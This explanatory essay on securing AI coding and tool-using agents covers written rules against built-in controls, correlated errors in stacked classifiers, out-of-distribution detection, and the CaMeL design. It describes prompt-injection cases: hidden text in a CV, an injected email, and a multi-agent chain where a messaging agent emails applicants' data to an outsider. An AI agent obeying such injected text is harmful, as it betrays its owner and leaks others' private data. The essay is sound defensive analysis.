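Developers who use AI agents to write software often state their security rules in ordinary sentences. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads such instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and the model interprets them along with everything else it reads. The product also has built-in controls, such as a deny rule that blocks a command before the agent can run it, but writing a sentence in CLAUDE.md doesn't turn them on.

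*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined how many of the written rules a built-in control could enforce without extra code. A search for words such as "must" and "never" in 481 public files found 4,661 candidate passages. A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and found a matching control for 16.6% of those. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 passages. Under their strictest standard, which required the control to cover the whole rule, the estimate was 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%).

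A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. The available controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they match commands and file paths but can't detect whether a file contains a secret. Another developer wanted the agent to publish a package only when making a release, but a deny rule would block publication even during a release. Some of these instructions need only extra code, such as a program that scans for secrets, but others require a judgement about meaning or purpose, which is a reason to use a classifier.

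A developer can't tell the two kinds of rule apart by their wording. Yan grouped the rules by the first search word each contained. The language model found matching controls for 23% of the "never" group and 7% of the "must" group, but the uncertainty was large and no word was a reliable sign. Claude Code also doesn't indicate which sentences it can enforce.

Teams may have added their own checks elsewhere, so the missing controls don't show that 95.6% of the rules go unenforced. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in the files that a practitioner read in full, and most of the files came from small, recent projects.

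### Stacking classifiers

If one classifier misses too many harmful requests, an owner can add others and refuse a request when any of them objects. Suppose there are three, and each misses 5%. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or one in 8,000. If they all fail on the same requests, it is still 5%, and the second and third classifiers add nothing.

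Yang used 560 harmful actions to measure where real checks fall between these extremes. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. The written rules missed 13.4% on their own. When the rules were combined with one of the judges, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

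Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. If *P* is the share that all the layers miss together and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the number is

ln *P* / ln *g*.

The two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 layers (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105), and the rules with one judge are equivalent to about 2.1. All four judges together were equivalent to between 1.65 and 1.79 layers, depending on how Yang counted actions that a judge had referred to a person. Using a judge from another company made little difference.

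Other studies have found similar overlaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more of the same mistakes when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment with AI-written programs in which a majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Yang couldn't establish why the judges failed together. Some actions may be harder to recognize as harmful, but estimates of how much of the overlap this explained ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

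A check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to a combination. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the written rules, the written rules' miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

Written rules won't always complement a judge so well. On 558 risky commands that another team had collected, the rules missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. Their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang also didn't test an attacker who adapts. Someone who knows the checks can look for an action that gets past all of them, and the average overlap doesn't show how hard such an action is to find.

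Each added classifier can also refuse legitimate requests. If each of the three wrongly refuses 1% of them, independently of the others, together they refuse 2.97%. In the company with a million requests a day, wrongful refusals would rise from about 10,000 to about 29,700. The rise would be smaller if the classifiers wrongly refused many of the same requests, so overlapping mistakes are an advantage on legitimate requests.

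### Refusing to answer on unfamiliar inputs

The small payroll classifier gave a score of 0.99999998 to a marketing employee who had opened 40 finance files, although its training data included nobody like her. A separate detector could compare each request with the training data and refuse those that differ too much from it, or pass them to a person. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and it gives a classifier something like default deny.

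The detector has to learn from familiar inputs alone, because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar ones will look like. In 2022, Fang and colleagues (not the group that studied CLIP's training data) published a theory of when this is possible, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended it. The theory covers a specified set of situations, each with its own source of familiar inputs and its own source of unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if a single training method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest possible error in every situation.

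Researchers have proved that no method can detect unfamiliar inputs in all possible situations. If a merger brings in employees whose requests look exactly like those of existing staff, no detector can tell the two groups apart. Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't show whether a new input that falls in a gap is familiar or unfamiliar.

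Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved a stronger version of this second result, then showed that further assumptions can make detection possible. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept only inputs within τ of some training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it refuses fewer familiar ones as it gets more training data. But the number of examples it needs has no fixed limit unless all the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size.

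Fang and colleagues likewise found that a detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar images if they differ clearly from the familiar ones in subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. An owner has to know something about how the unfamiliar inputs will differ, and an attacker may choose inputs that differ in other ways. An adversarial example can be very close to an ordinary image, so a detector that measures distance between images would accept it.

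A classifier that can decline to answer may also hold up many legitimate requests. Sarghaleh and Hazrati used conformal prediction to limit false accepts to 1%. The system met this target, but it withheld 69.5% of the requests that E-Document grants and 22.1% of those that Workforce grants. In a separate simulation, a classifier that answered only when it was at least 95% confident referred 75.7% of legitimate requests to a person. It refused almost none of them outright, so its false reject rate looked excellent. Whether referral is worthwhile depends on how quickly a person can answer. In that simulation, referring requests was the better choice only if a referral did less than about a fifth as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

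Somebody also has to be available to review the actions that a classifier flags. One of Yang's judges flagged 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. It missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if we count those reviews as successes, but 9.8% if nobody carries them out.

### Agents that read other people's text

A language-model agent often has to read text from strangers while acting with permissions from its owner. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV, and the model may follow that instruction.

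This resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A careless website inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can type something that the database executes. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text. The database then never treats the text as an instruction, whatever it contains.

Capabilities could have fixed Tymshare's compiler, which was a confused deputy, but David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give priority to the owner's instructions or mark which parts are data. Both methods make attacks harder, but neither creates a firm boundary inside the model. He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

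David C advises restricting what the whole system can do, using safeguards that don't depend on a language model. When a model reads text from somebody, its permissions should drop to what that person is allowed to do. An agent reading a stranger's email should be unable to open the payroll, whatever the email says. If an owner can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

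### CaMeL

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich put much of this into practice in 2025 with a design called CaMeL. Suppose Priya tells an agent to send the March payroll total to the auditor who emailed this morning. Following the descriptions in *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the request would go through these steps:

1. A "privileged" language model sees Priya's request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program finds the email, extracts the auditor's address, calculates the total and sends it.
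2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. When it needs somebody to read the email, it calls a "quarantined" language model that can't use any tools.
3. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, written rules check those records and allow or deny the action.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole payroll file, the agent won't forward it, because the program has no such step. The email might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, but the rules in step 4 can then block payroll data from being sent there. The language models do the reading and planning, which nobody could write as rules, and ordinary code controls the permissions.

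*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in its original evaluation, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in a standard test while completing a comparable number of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues later found a larger drop in completed tasks when they tested five models on professional tasks that several agents had to share. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In a separate test with attacks, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

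*SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL against 629 attacks, and none succeeded. But that version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own design, which let a few attacks through. Peters-Gill and colleagues had also left out the rules in step 4, which can themselves reduce the number of tasks completed. With such rules switched on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks in the tests for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), because the rules made many of the tasks impossible.

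Some of the loss in performance occurs because the privileged model has to write its program before any result arrives, while an ordinary agent can look at a search result and decide what to do next. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable performance.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In one experiment with three agents, all using CaMeL, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants and asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained an injected instruction. The database agent and the coordinator both treated it as data, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent read the whole request as trusted instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

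Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy was much like a parameterised query. They gave agents separate channels for instructions and data, and made the interpreter enforce the separation. None of their attacks then succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points on average. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned steps the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

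### Limiting the damage and lowering the odds

Suppose an injected email fools an agent 10% of the time, and a learned filter reduces this to 1%. An attacker who sends 500 emails still has a 99% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent, and the filter doesn't limit what the agent does once it is fooled. If access rules let the agent read only one payroll total and prevent it from sending anything outside the company, a successful attack does little damage. These rules also limit attacks nobody has thought of, since they don't depend on recognizing an attack.

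But permissions can't prevent harm that an agent does while using them as intended. An agent that answers customers must be allowed to write to strangers, and one of them may persuade it to promise a refund that the company doesn't offer. The company could stop the agent from paying refunds, but it can't use permissions to block false promises while allowing true ones. A classifier that catches nine out of ten false promises still prevents real harm.

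Learned defences inside the models also seem to have improved. Without CaMeL, the attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5, and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. But these attacks were not tailored to the newer models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which determined attackers broke through every leading model. A low success rate also doesn't always mean good defences. The attacks worked 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which completed 28% of ordinary tasks and may often have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions.

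Filters are more useful if somebody monitors them. If 10% of an attacker's emails work, the attacker fails nine times on average before one gets through. If 1% work, the average is 99 failures, and the extra 90 give the owner a chance to notice the attack and block the attacker in time. David C recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, because attackers will probably need several tries to refine their method.
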